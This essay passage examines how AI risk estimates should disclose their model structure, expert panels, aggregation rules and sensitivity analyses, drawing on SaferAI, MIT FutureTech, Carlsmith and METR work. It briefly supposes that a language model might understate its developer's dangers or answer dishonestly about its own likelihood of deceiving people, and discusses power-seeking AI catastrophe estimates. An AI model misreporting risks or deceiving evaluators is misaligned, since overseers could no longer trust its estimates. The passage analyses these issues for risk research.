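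An outsider with only the report can trace one baseline from its sources to a dollar figure and dispute any value along the way. For the other eight, the outsider can question the choice of scenario and the general structure but cannot rerun the whole calculation. The prompts matter a great deal because those eight scenarios depend on a language model's answers, and different prompts might produce different answers.

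### Bands instead of exact values

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) instead favour breadth over depth. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Their method has the assessor go through an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the ways it can act on the world, and the parts of society it could affect. For each of these, the assessor asks what harm could follow if it reached the highest level plausible for that system, then traces the path from the system to the harm, working both forwards, as in an event tree, and backwards, as in a fault tree.

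Wisakanto and colleagues ask the assessor to choose one of nine likelihood bands, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds below one in a trillion, and one of six severity levels. They argue that exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. A standard table converts each pair of likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. Severity covers deaths and environmental damage as well as financial losses, whereas Murray and colleagues expressed all harm in dollars.

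For every path, the assessor must record the steps, the assumptions and their justification, the quality of the evidence, known uncertainties and possible biases, and how the result would change if a critical assumption changed. An outsider would learn a lot from this record about why the assessor chose a band, but might still be unable to reproduce the choice. Suppose a path has three steps and the assessor places each in a band from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. The probability of the whole path could then be anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, and an outsider could learn why the assessor settled on one part of that range only from the written reasoning.

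Their summary, which they call a report card, also gives the highest risk level among the scenarios instead of adding them together, so that mild risks can't dilute a severe one in an average. But if ten independent scenarios of equal severity each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, the probability that at least one occurs is almost 1 in 100, and the highest single level doesn't reflect that. The method also produces a table that counts the scenarios at each combination of likelihood and severity, and a log of the reasoning behind them. Wisakanto and colleagues want people to read all three together. If a developer published only the report card, readers couldn't see how many smaller risks had accumulated.

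Wisakanto and colleagues posted the spreadsheet and a user guide on their project's website, in an early version still undergoing user testing. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues call the approach systematic but say that it could produce an overwhelming choice of scenarios. Their own nine scenarios are much easier to examine one by one.

### When structure matters more than the numbers

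Critics of a risk estimate tend to argue about its parameters, because it is easy to reply that a probability of 0.5 should be 0.4. The model's structure can matter more. Suppose an attack has three steps and each succeeds half the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5³, or 0.125.

Now suppose that all three steps depend on a shared capability, such as skill at finding software flaws, and that an attacker is equally likely to have it or lack it. With the capability, each step succeeds 90% of the time, and without it, 10%. Each step still succeeds half the time overall, but the probability of the whole attack is now

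0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

If an attack has three steps, each with a 0.5 probability of success, it is nearly three times as likely to succeed when the steps share a capability as when they are independent. To get the same result with independent steps, an analyst would have to raise all three probabilities from 0.5 to 0.71. The gap widens as attacks get longer. With ten steps, the probability that the attack succeeds is about 0.001 if the steps are independent and 0.17 if they share the capability.

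Murray and colleagues tried to capture such dependence by asking experts for the probability of success at each step given success at the previous one. In the three-step example, the right answers are 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89, because an attacker who has completed the earlier steps probably has the capability. These multiply to 0.365. An expert who overlooks the dependence and answers 0.5 each time brings the estimate back down to 0.125. An outsider therefore needs the exact wording of the question as well as the answers.

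Dependence can lower the risk as well as raise it. If the attacker needs only one of the three steps to work, the probability of success is 0.875 when the steps are independent and 0.635 when they share the capability. So if the analysts ignored a dependence, readers need to know how the steps combine to tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

Another structural choice is whether a list of steps describes how things go wrong or how they go right. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, all of which had to happen. The AI researcher Nate Soares replied in 2022 that this makes catastrophe look like a narrow target, and that one could just as well assume catastrophe by default and list the things that must go right to prevent it. If each list has six independent steps, each with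 a probability of one half, the probability of catastrophe is 1.6% with Carlsmith's structure and 98.4% with Soares's.

Carlsmith's calculation gives the probability that a series of events leads to catastrophe. It does not consider whether something else might happen first, such as the discovery of a reliable way to keep AI under control or an unrelated disaster. A modeller with experience in health economics measured the effect of this subtler assumption in an essay for a contest on AI risk organised by the funder Open Philanthropy. The modeller rebuilt the calculation as a race between these outcomes, using dates and probabilities from a 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk, and simulated it thousands of times. With the probabilities of the steps unchanged, the estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

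The survey results show why. The median date was between 2054 and 2057 for a catastrophe and 2060 for solving the control problem. If an analyst uses only the medians, the solution always arrives a few years too late. But in about 20% of the answers, the solution came before the catastrophe, and the simulation included those cases.

The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Some of the missing probability moved to other disasters, such as nuclear war, so humanity's total risk fell by less. The modeller treated the solution as a single event that removes the danger entirely, and admitted that some of the survey's questions were ambiguous. The essay claims only that the new structure suits a question with a deadline, which in the contest was 2070, not that it is better than Carlsmith's for every purpose. Still, a reader who checked only Carlsmith's six probabilities could not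 have found the assumption that the essay relaxed. The modeller urged people who publish estimates of AI risk to describe their models' structure explicitly, and complained that many only hint at it.

### What missing scenarios do to the total

The argument for treating an incomplete estimate as a lower bound is that expected losses from separate scenarios add up and no scenario has a negative loss. If analysts have estimated nine scenarios correctly, the true total is at least the sum of those nine, because omitted scenarios can only add to it.

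SaferAI's work shows how much a set of risk models can leave out. Murray and colleagues wanted to cover a good share of common and damaging attacks, but often had to narrow a scenario to estimate it more accurately, and they say that wider coverage would require many more risk models. They did not try to model entirely new kinds of attack. None of their nine scenarios is a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, so adding up the nine estimates would miss that danger altogether. GovAI modelled it separately, using worms similar to WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused damage around the world in 2017. It identified the main bottleneck as developing "elite exploits", which take over widely used software without any action by the user, and critics can test that specific claim.

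A partial total is a true lower bound only if the scenarios don't overlap, since overlap can count the same loss twice. SaferAI's model of criminals who steal and sell passwords includes losses from later ransomware attacks by the buyers. The two ransomware scenarios probably don't count those losses again, because their attacks begin with a flaw in an internet-facing program instead of a stolen password. Readers can see this only because Murray and colleagues published how each attack begins.

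The estimates for the included scenarios must also not be too high, and some of SaferAI's assumptions push them up. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, reasoning that determined people can still get around most safeguards. They also left out new defences that companies might adopt in response. If safeguards improve or defenders adapt quickly, the nine estimates could overstate the risk by more than the missing scenarios would add.

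The argument is also weaker for uplift than for total losses. A scenario can't have a negative loss, but AI can reduce the loss from a scenario, for instance by helping companies find flaws before criminals do. Leaving out such a scenario overstates the uplift.

If the conditions hold, a lower bound can show that a system exceeds a risk threshold but not that it stays below one. The imaginary regulator in the extortion example allowed an AI system to add at most $20m to the expected yearly loss. If extortion alone adds $28.9m and AI doesn't reduce losses elsewhere, the system fails regardless of the other scenarios. With the developer's safeguards, extortion adds $15.9m. The system then passes only if espionage, sabotage, fraud and everything else the analysts left out add less than $4.1m in total.

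## Disclosing what the experts said

Readers can't tell from a risk model's published steps where its values came from. In a real version of the extortion example, the 0.6 probability of entering a company's network with AI would probably come from experts. To dispute it, a reader would need to know who the experts were, what they were asked, what each of them answered, and how the analysts combined their answers.

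### From invitation to second estimate

Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method. In Delphi, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. IDEA adds a discussion between the two rounds. Researchers have also used IDEA in environmental risk assessment and political science.

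Readers need to know how many experts were invited, how they were selected, and what their backgrounds, employers and financial interests are. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine accepted. The researchers call these nine a convenience sample, meaning a group chosen for its availability. The other 34 may have held different views, for instance if people who find the subject alarming are more willing to give up weeks of their time. Someone who sells security software may gain from a high estimate, while someone who works for an AI developer may gain from a low one, as could all 16 of the employees Anthropic surveyed.

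The next things to disclose are the experts' briefing and the exact questions they answered. SaferAI's experts knew each parameter's baseline value and estimated how AI at five levels of ability, each defined by a test task, would change it. They saw all five task descriptions at once. Murray and colleagues suspect that this may have encouraged the experts to raise their answers steadily from the easiest task to the hardest. A reader who didn't know that the experts saw the tasks together might take the steady rise as evidence about AI's effects.

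Each expert then answers alone. In IDEA, experts choose a confidence level for each range they give, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. The ranges mean little without these confidence levels. If two experts both answer 0.2 to 0.6, but one is 50% confident and the other is 90% confident, the first is much less certain.

Answering so many questions is tiring for experts. SaferAI's risk model of ransomware against small companies had ten parameters with five tasks each, so a full set would have required each expert to give 50 estimates per round, all with written reasons. To reduce the burden, Murray and colleagues didn't ask about parameters whose baseline probability was already at least 85%. Readers need to know about such omissions, or they may assume that an expert considered every value.

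In the discussion stage, forecasters with strong track records led an online workshop where the experts compared their estimates and reasons. The reasons matter because two experts can give the same number on different grounds. Suppose both put the chance of a successful attack at 0.3, one because she thinks AI systems write poor malware and the other because he expects companies to improve their defences. A test showing that AI now writes excellent malware should change only the first expert's answer.

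After the workshop, the experts answered again in private. If three experts' estimates move from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the third may have learned a fact that the others already knew, or may have deferred to a confident colleague. The final estimates are the same in both cases, so readers can try to tell which happened only if the analysts publish both rounds and each expert's reason for changing.

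### Naming the experts

If analysts name the experts, readers can check their qualifications and interests and compare their answers with what they have said elsewhere. But an employee who thinks their company's product is dangerous may give a milder answer if a manager can see who gave it. Anonymity also makes it easier for experts to disagree with a famous colleague or change their minds.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run by researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. Many of the paper's 188 authors served on the panel, and it thanks other participants by name, but it doesn't attribute any answer to a person. Readers can look up many of the participants, but they can't check whether those who work for AI developers gave lower estimates.

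Analysts could also give each expert a code, so that readers can follow "Expert 4" through every question and both rounds. On a small panel, though, listing employers beside the codes could identify someone, such as the only one of nine experts who works for an AI developer. Analysts could reduce this risk by listing only broad categories of employer, or by adopting the tiered disclosure that Jackson and colleagues recommend for risk modelling and showing some details only to vetted reviewers. Some experts don't need this protection, including those who signed their reviews of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI.

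### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.0001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. The arithmetic mean is 0.022. The geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five numbers multiplied together, is 0.0025. The median, or middle answer, is 0.001. The rule for combining the answers can alone change the result 22-fold. If a regulator set a risk threshold of 0.01, the AI system would fail under the arithmetic mean and pass under the other two rules.

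The highest answer accounts for 89% of the arithmetic mean. Without that expert, the arithmetic mean falls to 0.003, while the median stays at 0.001. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low answers. If the most optimistic expert had said one in ten million instead of one in 10,000, the geometric mean would have dropped to 0.0006, and a single answer of zero would have made it zero. The arithmetic mean would hardly have changed in either case.

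The arithmetic mean makes sense if any of the five experts could be right and we want the expected loss across all those possibilities. The geometric mean suits answers that tend to be wrong by some factor and are too high about as often as too low. The median protects the result from a careless extreme answer, but it also gives little influence to an expert who has noticed a danger the others missed. A critic who has the five answers can try all three rules in a minute and can see that the experts disagreed, which the 0.001 alone doesn't show.

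Analysts must also decide when to combine the experts' answers. Suppose one expert expects ten attackers a year, each making one attempt with a 0.1 chance of success, and another expects 100 attackers with a 0.5 chance. The first expects one successful attack and the second expects 50, for an average of 25.5. Averaging the parameters first gives 55 attackers with a 0.3 chance, or 16.5 successful attacks. Murray and colleagues avoided averaging the parameters first by using one randomly chosen expert's values throughout each run of their simulation, with every expert equally likely to be chosen.

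### Weighting experts by their performance

Weighting experts equally gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a method that bases the weights on performance. Along with the real questions, experts answer test questions whose answers only the analysts know. For each question, an expert gives a low, middle and high value, judging that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below the low value, a 50% chance of falling below the middle value and a 95% chance of falling below the high value.

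The analysts then compare these expected shares, pᵢ, with the shares of true answers that actually fell in each interval, sᵢ. With N test questions, they calculate

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and use a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the expert's stated chances were right. That probability is the calibration score.

For example, suppose two experts answer 20 test questions. For the first, the true answers fall in the four intervals 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, exactly as expected, so the calibration score is 1. For the second, they fall 3, 7, 7 and 3 times, so the formula gives about 6.1 and the calibration score is about 0.10. The second expert's ranges are too narrow, since six true answers fall outside them and only two should.

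Cooke's method also has an information score, which rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise do well on calibration by being vague. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and analysts can set the weight to zero for anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff. Even if the second expert's information score were twice the first's, the second would get only about 17% of the total weight.

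Weighting experts by their answers to test questions depends on those questions resembling the real ones. For ransomware, analysts could ask about attack statistics that have been collected but not yet published. There are no past AI catastrophes to ask about, so the weights would reflect skill at some other kind of question. Readers would need to see the test questions, each expert's answers and the resulting weights, and it would also help them to see the result with equal weights.

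### What SaferAI found in its experts' answers

Murray and colleagues had no test questions with known answers, so they looked for signs of quality in the estimates themselves. For each expert, they measured the rank correlation between how wide the expert's ranges were and how far the expert's best guesses were from the group average. They reasoned that an expert who disagrees with equally well-informed colleagues should be less certain. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. The expert with the lowest correlation was about as confident when far from the group average as when close to it.

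This doesn't show who was right. An expert with good evidence the others lacked would have reason to be both confident and far from the average. Murray and colleagues also warn that all nine experts might be far from the truth.

Individual answers revealed problems that an average would have hidden. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline. Murray and colleagues think the expert overlooked the baseline, but an expert could also believe that AI hinders attackers. A reader would check the written reasons to find out. Another expert gave the same estimate for all five tasks, as if the AI system's capability made no difference.

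The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks became harder. The choice of aggregation rule therefore matters most for the estimates for advanced AI systems.

### Language models in place of experts

The nine risk models needed thousands of estimates, far more than nine busy people could provide. For the eight scenarios without human estimates, Murray and colleagues prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary specialists with different backgrounds. A human specialist then checked the results for implausible values.

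Murray and colleagues compared the simulated experts with the human ones on ransomware against small companies. For probabilities, the simulated answers were within 6% of the human answers on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, they were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound when a risk model multiplies its parameters, so two quantities that are each 70% lower make the product 11 times smaller. In the full calculation, the increase in risk based on the human answers could be more than ten times the increase based on the simulated ones.

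Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues note that the simulated experts resembled the more conservative humans and may have systematically underestimated the total risk. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, a human panel would have estimated much higher losses in those too. But one comparison, involving only nine people, can't establish that it does.

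The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. This might be because the evidence pointed clearly in one direction, or because five experts simulated by one language model tend to give similar estimates. They were sometimes inconsistent, estimating that an AI system able to solve a harder task would help attackers less than one that could solve only easier tasks, although they had been told that the more capable system could solve all the easier tasks as well. A second round, which usually improves human estimates, made no significant difference, so Murray and colleagues used only one.

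Using AI systems to estimate the risk from AI is also somewhat circular. SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on one of the two hacking tests to help define the AI of late 2025, so the model was estimating how much criminals would gain from an AI system about as good at hacking as itself. This overlap gives readers a reason to check the answers for bias, though it doesn't prove there was any.

Language models learn from published text, so they may repeat existing estimates and make them look independently confirmed. They may also share gaps in knowledge, and a model that can't identify a new way to attack a network will leave it out of its estimate. A developer might also have trained its model to play down the dangers of its products. The problem is worst for misalignment, because an analyst who asks an AI system how likely it is to deceive people must assume that it answers honestly.

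One advantage of language models over a human panel is that outsiders can repeat the exercise. If analysts publish the prompts, the model version and all the answers, a critic can run the prompts again, change the simulated experts, or use another developer's model. If several unrelated models give similar estimates, a quirk of one company's training can't explain the agreement, but the models may still share errors because they were trained on similar texts.

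### The MIT FutureTech study

Saeri and colleagues surveyed a much larger panel and asked about whole risks instead of separate parameters. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, covering 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. For each risk in their area of expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

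On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies added no safeguards specific to AI. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%.

| Input | What the paper discloses | What it leaves open |
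|---|---|---|
| Experts | Recruitment methods, entry criteria, types of employer, regions, funder | How answers varied with employer or interests |
| Questions | Definitions of the risks and the full scale of harm | Which kind of harm each expert had in mind |
| Answers | Averages, and the number of experts for each risk (34 to 163) | Each person's estimate |
| Reasons | Selected comments on each risk, without names | Which estimate each comment supported |
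| Revisions | 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds | How far people moved, and why |
| Aggregation | Arithmetic means | What other rules would give |

Saeri and colleagues say that all their data are publicly available online, so a critic may be able to fill some of these gaps.

Using arithmetic means affects the headline. In an invented example, four of 34 experts put a risk at 90% and the other 30 put it at 1%. The mean is 11.5%, so the risk counts as above 10%, even though almost every expert put it far below that. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about how probable catastrophic harm was, so the medians could be quite different from the means. Sampling error also matters. The mean for false information was 12.8%, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 8.9% to 18.1%, so another panel might have put it below 10%.

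A critic can inspect the definition of "catastrophic", which included more than a million deaths, financial losses of at least $100bn, and the collapse of democracy worldwide. US government agencies typically value preventing a death at more than $10m. At $10m a death, a loss of $100bn is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, so the financial threshold was 100 times lower than the one for deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of harm may not be equivalent and that experts may have concentrated on one of them. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks refers to mass death and how much to financial losses from hacking.

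The published comments suggest that the experts also interpreted the questions differently. One wrote that losses from biased AI would be hard to keep below $20bn a year. Over five years that comes to $100bn, so this expert seems to have counted many smaller losses as a catastrophe. Another asked whether harm meant all harm involving AI (total risk) or only the difference from a world without it (uplift). Averaging such answers combines estimates of different things, and a critic can see this only because Saeri and colleagues published some of the comments.

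Readers can also judge how the researchers chose the panel. Of 826 people invited directly or nominated by colleagues, 163 completed the survey, about the same share as accepted SaferAI's invitation. Others put themselves forward. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed the study's design, and two of the paper's authors list the bank as their employer. The researchers say the bank did not influence the data or their interpretation.

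In later rounds, the experts saw AI-generated summaries of one another's comments. The paper reproduces one summary of 12 comments on misalignment, according to which scepticism about pragmatic safeguards "dominates". A summary like that could sway an expert revising an estimate, although the experts could also open the full comments.

The paper also gives inconsistent thresholds for consensus. The share of experts who had to choose the median answer is more than 60% in the main text but more than 50% in the supplement. This doesn't affect the probabilities of catastrophe, because the researchers tested for consensus only on questions about who is vulnerable to the risks and who is responsible for them.

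In a press release on GlobeNewswire (2026), Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at the 10% level as intolerable. The paper makes a similar comparison, but it calls 10% a descriptive reference level and warns that small changes to the scale of harm could move a risk across it. The press release adds that the 24 probabilities should not be combined into a single figure, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps a terrorist build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all described the same catastrophe.

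The study has no risk model that could show where the answer lies between these extremes. The experts also judged each risk as a whole, so even a critic with all the data couldn't trace a disagreement between two of them to a particular parameter.

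## Disclosing how the result depends on its assumptions

When experts disagree about a parameter, a sensitivity analysis can show a critic whether the disagreement could change the conclusion. Suppose the analysts in the invented extortion example give a range for each parameter, and a regulator caps the total expected loss from extortion at $50m a year. At the analysts' best guesses, the expected loss with AI is $38.9m, so the AI system passes.

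### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to move one parameter to each end of its range while the others stay at their best guesses.

| Parameter | Best guess | Range | Loss at the ends of the range | Value at which the loss reaches $50m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 30 | 20 to 60 | $25.9m to $77.8m | 38.6 |
| Attempts per group per year | 12 | 8 to 15 | $25.9m to $48.6m | 15.4 |
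| Probability of success | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.18 | $21.6m to $77.8m | 0.116 |
| Damage per success | $1.2m | $0.8m to $3m | $25.9m to $97.2m | $1.54m |

Each parameter changes the loss less than fourfold. The results are easy to interpret because when only one input changes, it must have caused the difference.

But several best guesses could be wrong in the same direction. With all four parameters at their low ends, the loss is $6.4m, and with all four at their high ends it is $486m, about 76 times as much. The errors also compound. Doubling either the number of groups or the probability of success adds $38.9m to the loss, but doubling both adds $116.6m.

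Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, used geometry to show how little an analyst explores by changing one parameter at a time. If three parameters are the dimensions of a cube, with the best guesses at its centre, the analyst can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, where all three parameters are extreme at once. Every point the analyst tries lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and that sphere fills about half of the cube. The equivalent figure is 31% with four parameters and 0.25% with the ten in SaferAI's model of ransomware against small companies. Even these figures overstate the coverage, because the analyst tries only points along a few straight lines through the centre.

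However, untested combinations of assumptions don't always produce surprises. The extortion model just multiplies its parameters, so a critic who knows this can multiply the four separate effects (3, 1.9, 3.6 and 3.75) to get the combined factor of 76. In other models, the separate effects can be misleading. Suppose an attacker has two independent ways into a network, each with a 90% chance of working. Blocking either one lowers the chance of getting in only from 99% to 90%, so an analyst who tests them separately might conclude that neither matters much, even though blocking both lowers the chance to zero.

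*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed highly cited papers from many disciplines. The published version reported that 42% of them failed to explore the range of possible inputs properly. It suggests that modellers keep changing one input at a time because many learned to think that way, they trust their best guesses, and a model is more likely to crash when many inputs change at once. Some may also dislike the answer, because an honest analysis can produce a range of results so wide that it embarrasses whoever commissioned the work. That may tempt modellers to "massage" the input ranges until the output looks better.

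### How wrong an assumption must be

The last column of the table gives each assumption's break-even value, the point at which the decision changes. If the other best guesses are right, a critic can challenge the release with evidence that the probability of success is above 0.116, without knowing its true value. Two experts who put it at 0.13 and 0.18 disagree about the loss but agree that the system should fail.

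The model multiplies four parameters, so the loss reaches $50m if any one of them is 29% above its best guess. That error is more plausible for some parameters than for others. Average damage of $1.54m is well within the experts' range, whereas 15.4 attempts a year is just outside it. Anyone who accepts the ranges therefore doesn't need to debate the number of attempts, unless another best guess is also too low. If all four are too low, an error of only 6.5% in each takes the loss past $50m.

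The analysts can also check which limits the estimate is precise enough to decide. With every combination of values in the table, the system passes under a limit of $500m and fails under a limit of $5m. An estimate that is uncertain by a factor of 76 is therefore enough to decide both cases, but deciding whether the system passes under a limit of $50m would take better evidence.

### Varying all the inputs together

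Saltelli and colleagues distinguish uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain a result is, from sensitivity analysis, which traces that uncertainty to the inputs. In a variance-based analysis, analysts do both by letting every input vary at once. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If Y is the loss and Xᵢ is one of the parameters, that parameter's first-order Sobol index is

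Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here, E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average loss when that parameter is fixed at a given value and the others vary. The index is the share of the variance that analysts could expect to remove by learning the parameter's true value. An index of 1 means this parameter accounts for all the variance.

Suppose every value in each range is equally likely and the parameters are independent. The average loss is then $100.5m. If the analysts fix the number of groups at 20 and let everything else vary, the average falls to $50.3m, and at 60 groups it is $150.8m. The variance of these averages across all group counts from 20 to 60 is 22.3% of the total variance, so the Sobol index for groups is 0.223. The indices for attempts, success and damage are 0.083, 0.285 and 0.299. The remaining 11% of the variance comes from interactions between parameters, such as a large number of groups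 combined with unusually heavy damage.

A critic can use the indices to decide what to investigate. Learning the true damage per attack would remove about 30% of the variance on average, compared with 8% for the number of attempts. A study of ransom payments would therefore narrow the estimate more than a study of how often criminals attack.

However, the indices depend on the ranges. If the analysts had given damage a range of $1m to $1.5m, its index would have fallen from 0.30 to about 0.05, and a critic might have ignored the parameter that mattered most. Analysts therefore need to publish the ranges, the evidence for them, and how probable they consider the values within each range.

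Those probabilities can change the decision. The average loss of $100.5m is far above the $38.9m from the best guesses because the ranges extend further upwards than downwards. If the analysts instead give the best guess four times the weight of each end, as SaferAI did for quantities, the average falls to $55.6m. Both averages exceed the limit but the best-guess figure does not, so the regulator needs to specify which figure the limit applies to.

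### Dividing the increase among its causes

The amount of AI's effect that analysts attribute to each parameter can depend on the order in which they change the parameters. In the example, AI raises the expected loss from $10m to $38.9m. Raising the number of groups adds $5m if the analysts do it first, but $13m if they do it after raising the other three parameters.

A Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over every possible order. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. The four parameters can change in 24 orders, and the extra groups add $8.6m on average. Murray and colleagues did the calculation in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so that the order no longer matters. Each parameter's share is then the logarithm of its own increase divided by the logarithm of the total increase. For groups,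 this is

ln(1.5) / ln(3.888) = 0.30

By this method, the extra groups account for 30% of the uplift, extra attempts for 13%, the higher probability of success for 43% and greater damage for 13%. A critic asking how AI makes extortion worse therefore has most reason to start with the probability of success. But damage accounts for about 30% of the uncertainty, despite its small share of the uplift. A developer choosing safeguards and a researcher choosing what to study could reasonably concentrate on different parameters.

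Murray and colleagues applied this attribution to SaferAI's nine cyberattack scenarios and found that no parameter dominated in all of them. The same parameter could drive the increase in risk in one scenario and lower the risk in another. The number of attempts was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts' rationales were that more frequent attacks could attract the police and that attackers might lack the infrastructure for them. Critics therefore can't settle an argument about all nine scenarios by disputing one kind of parameter.

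These percentages don't show how much the risk changed, so readers also need the underlying increases. Murray and colleagues scaled the contributions so that their absolute values always add up to 100%. If AI made attacks 20% more frequent and cut the damage per attack by a sixth, the expected loss would stay the same, but the two parameters would score +50% and −50%. Some of SaferAI's negative scores also came partly from the simulated experts' narrow ranges, which lowered the averages.

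Murray and colleagues measured uncertainty separately with Borgonovo's delta index, which measures how far the whole distribution of losses shifts when analysts fix one parameter. Unlike a Sobol index, the delta index doesn't depend on the variance, which a few enormous losses can dominate. They found that fixing any one parameter left much of the uncertainty unexplained, and concluded that all four parameters contributed similarly. That observation alone doesn't support the conclusion. In the extortion example, no parameter explains more than 30% of the variance, but damage still contributes more than three times as much as attempts.

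The estimates also became more uncertain in almost every scenario as the assumed AI system became more capable. For ransomware against small companies, extreme losses became more prominent at higher capabilities in the distributions from human experts, but not in those from simulated experts. The other eight scenarios relied entirely on simulated experts, so their results may understate how much harder it is to judge future systems.

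### Switching structural assumptions

None of these methods shows how the result would change if the model's structure were wrong. To find out, analysts have to build another version of the model and compare the results. In the extortion example, adding a second independent method of taking control raises the expected loss to $58.3m, which exceeds the $50m limit even though every original value is unchanged.

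Changing the model's structure in other ways can raise or lower the expected loss. The original model treats all the groups alike. In one alternative, half of them are skilled, with a 0.15 probability of success and $2m of damage per success, while the others have a 0.03 probability and do $0.4m of damage per success. The averages across groups are still 0.09 and $1.2m, but the expected loss rises to $56.2m because the groups that succeed most often also do the most damage. In another version, companies use AI to defend themselves and undo half of the rise in the probability of success, which lowers the expected loss to $30.2m.

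Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus at their workshop that the field needs many risk models. If models with different structures give similar results, readers can have more confidence in those results, and if the results diverge, readers learn which structural assumptions matter most. Two models might also give different estimates of the yearly loss but identify the same safeguard as the most helpful, which is enough for some decisions.

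Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging the results of several models, as weather forecasters do. The average of the four extortion models is $45.9m, which meets the limit even though two of the four models do not. Weather forecasters can give more weight to models that have predicted well, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. The weights would be another disputable judgement, so analysts who publish an average should also publish the separate results.

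### METR's analysis of its time horizons

One of the most detailed published examples concerns a measure of capability, not of risk. The evaluator METR estimates the time horizons of AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which the system is predicted to succeed half the time. METR tests each system on about 230 tasks and fits the curve

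probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) explained a mistake in the time horizon calculation. A term meant to stabilise the fit had penalised steep curves. The resulting flatter curves fell to a 50% success rate at longer task lengths, which overstated the time horizons of the strongest systems. Correcting the mistake lowered recent results by up to 20%. The paper also reported how other defensible modelling choices would have changed the results.

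| Change | Effect on the 50% time horizons of recent AI systems |
|---|---|
| Using other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out the publicly available tasks | Usually within 10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Capping the length of tasks at eight hours | 10% to 15% lower |
| Correcting for errors in the lengths of tasks | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from no change to 60% lower |
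| Drawing a different sample of tasks | Often up to twice as high or half as high |

The choice of tasks affects the result most, and METR's published confidence intervals already allow for it. Human completion times are especially uncertain for the longest tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest were estimated.

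The researcher also found that better performance could lower the score. When they replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which moved the point of 50% success towards longer tasks. A reader who saw only the 12-hour figure would have had no reason to suspect that mistakes on short tasks had raised it.

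Combining changes made a larger difference, as with the extortion parameters. Leaving out the public tasks reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, and adding METR's correction for errors in task lengths reduced it further, to 5 hours 20 minutes. If a developer had promised extra safeguards once a system's horizon reached eight hours, the original figure would have triggered them, but neither of these would. The researcher warned against relying on the corrected figures because the method extrapolates from very noisy simulations. Still, most of the alternatives gave lower figures, which is some reason to think the original was too high.

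In January, one of the original study's main authors had already cautioned in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstated the precision of the measurements. The March analysis gave readers a way to judge how much precision to expect. An outsider could now dispute a particular curve or set of tasks and say roughly how much changing it would move the result.

### When a stable result is wrong

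According to Jackson and colleagues, if the result hardly responds to a parameter, an error in that parameter may matter less. If the parameters keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the values, the model is at least internally coherent. Neither finding guarantees that the model describes the world accurately, so a conclusion that barely changes when analysts vary their assumptions may still be wrong.

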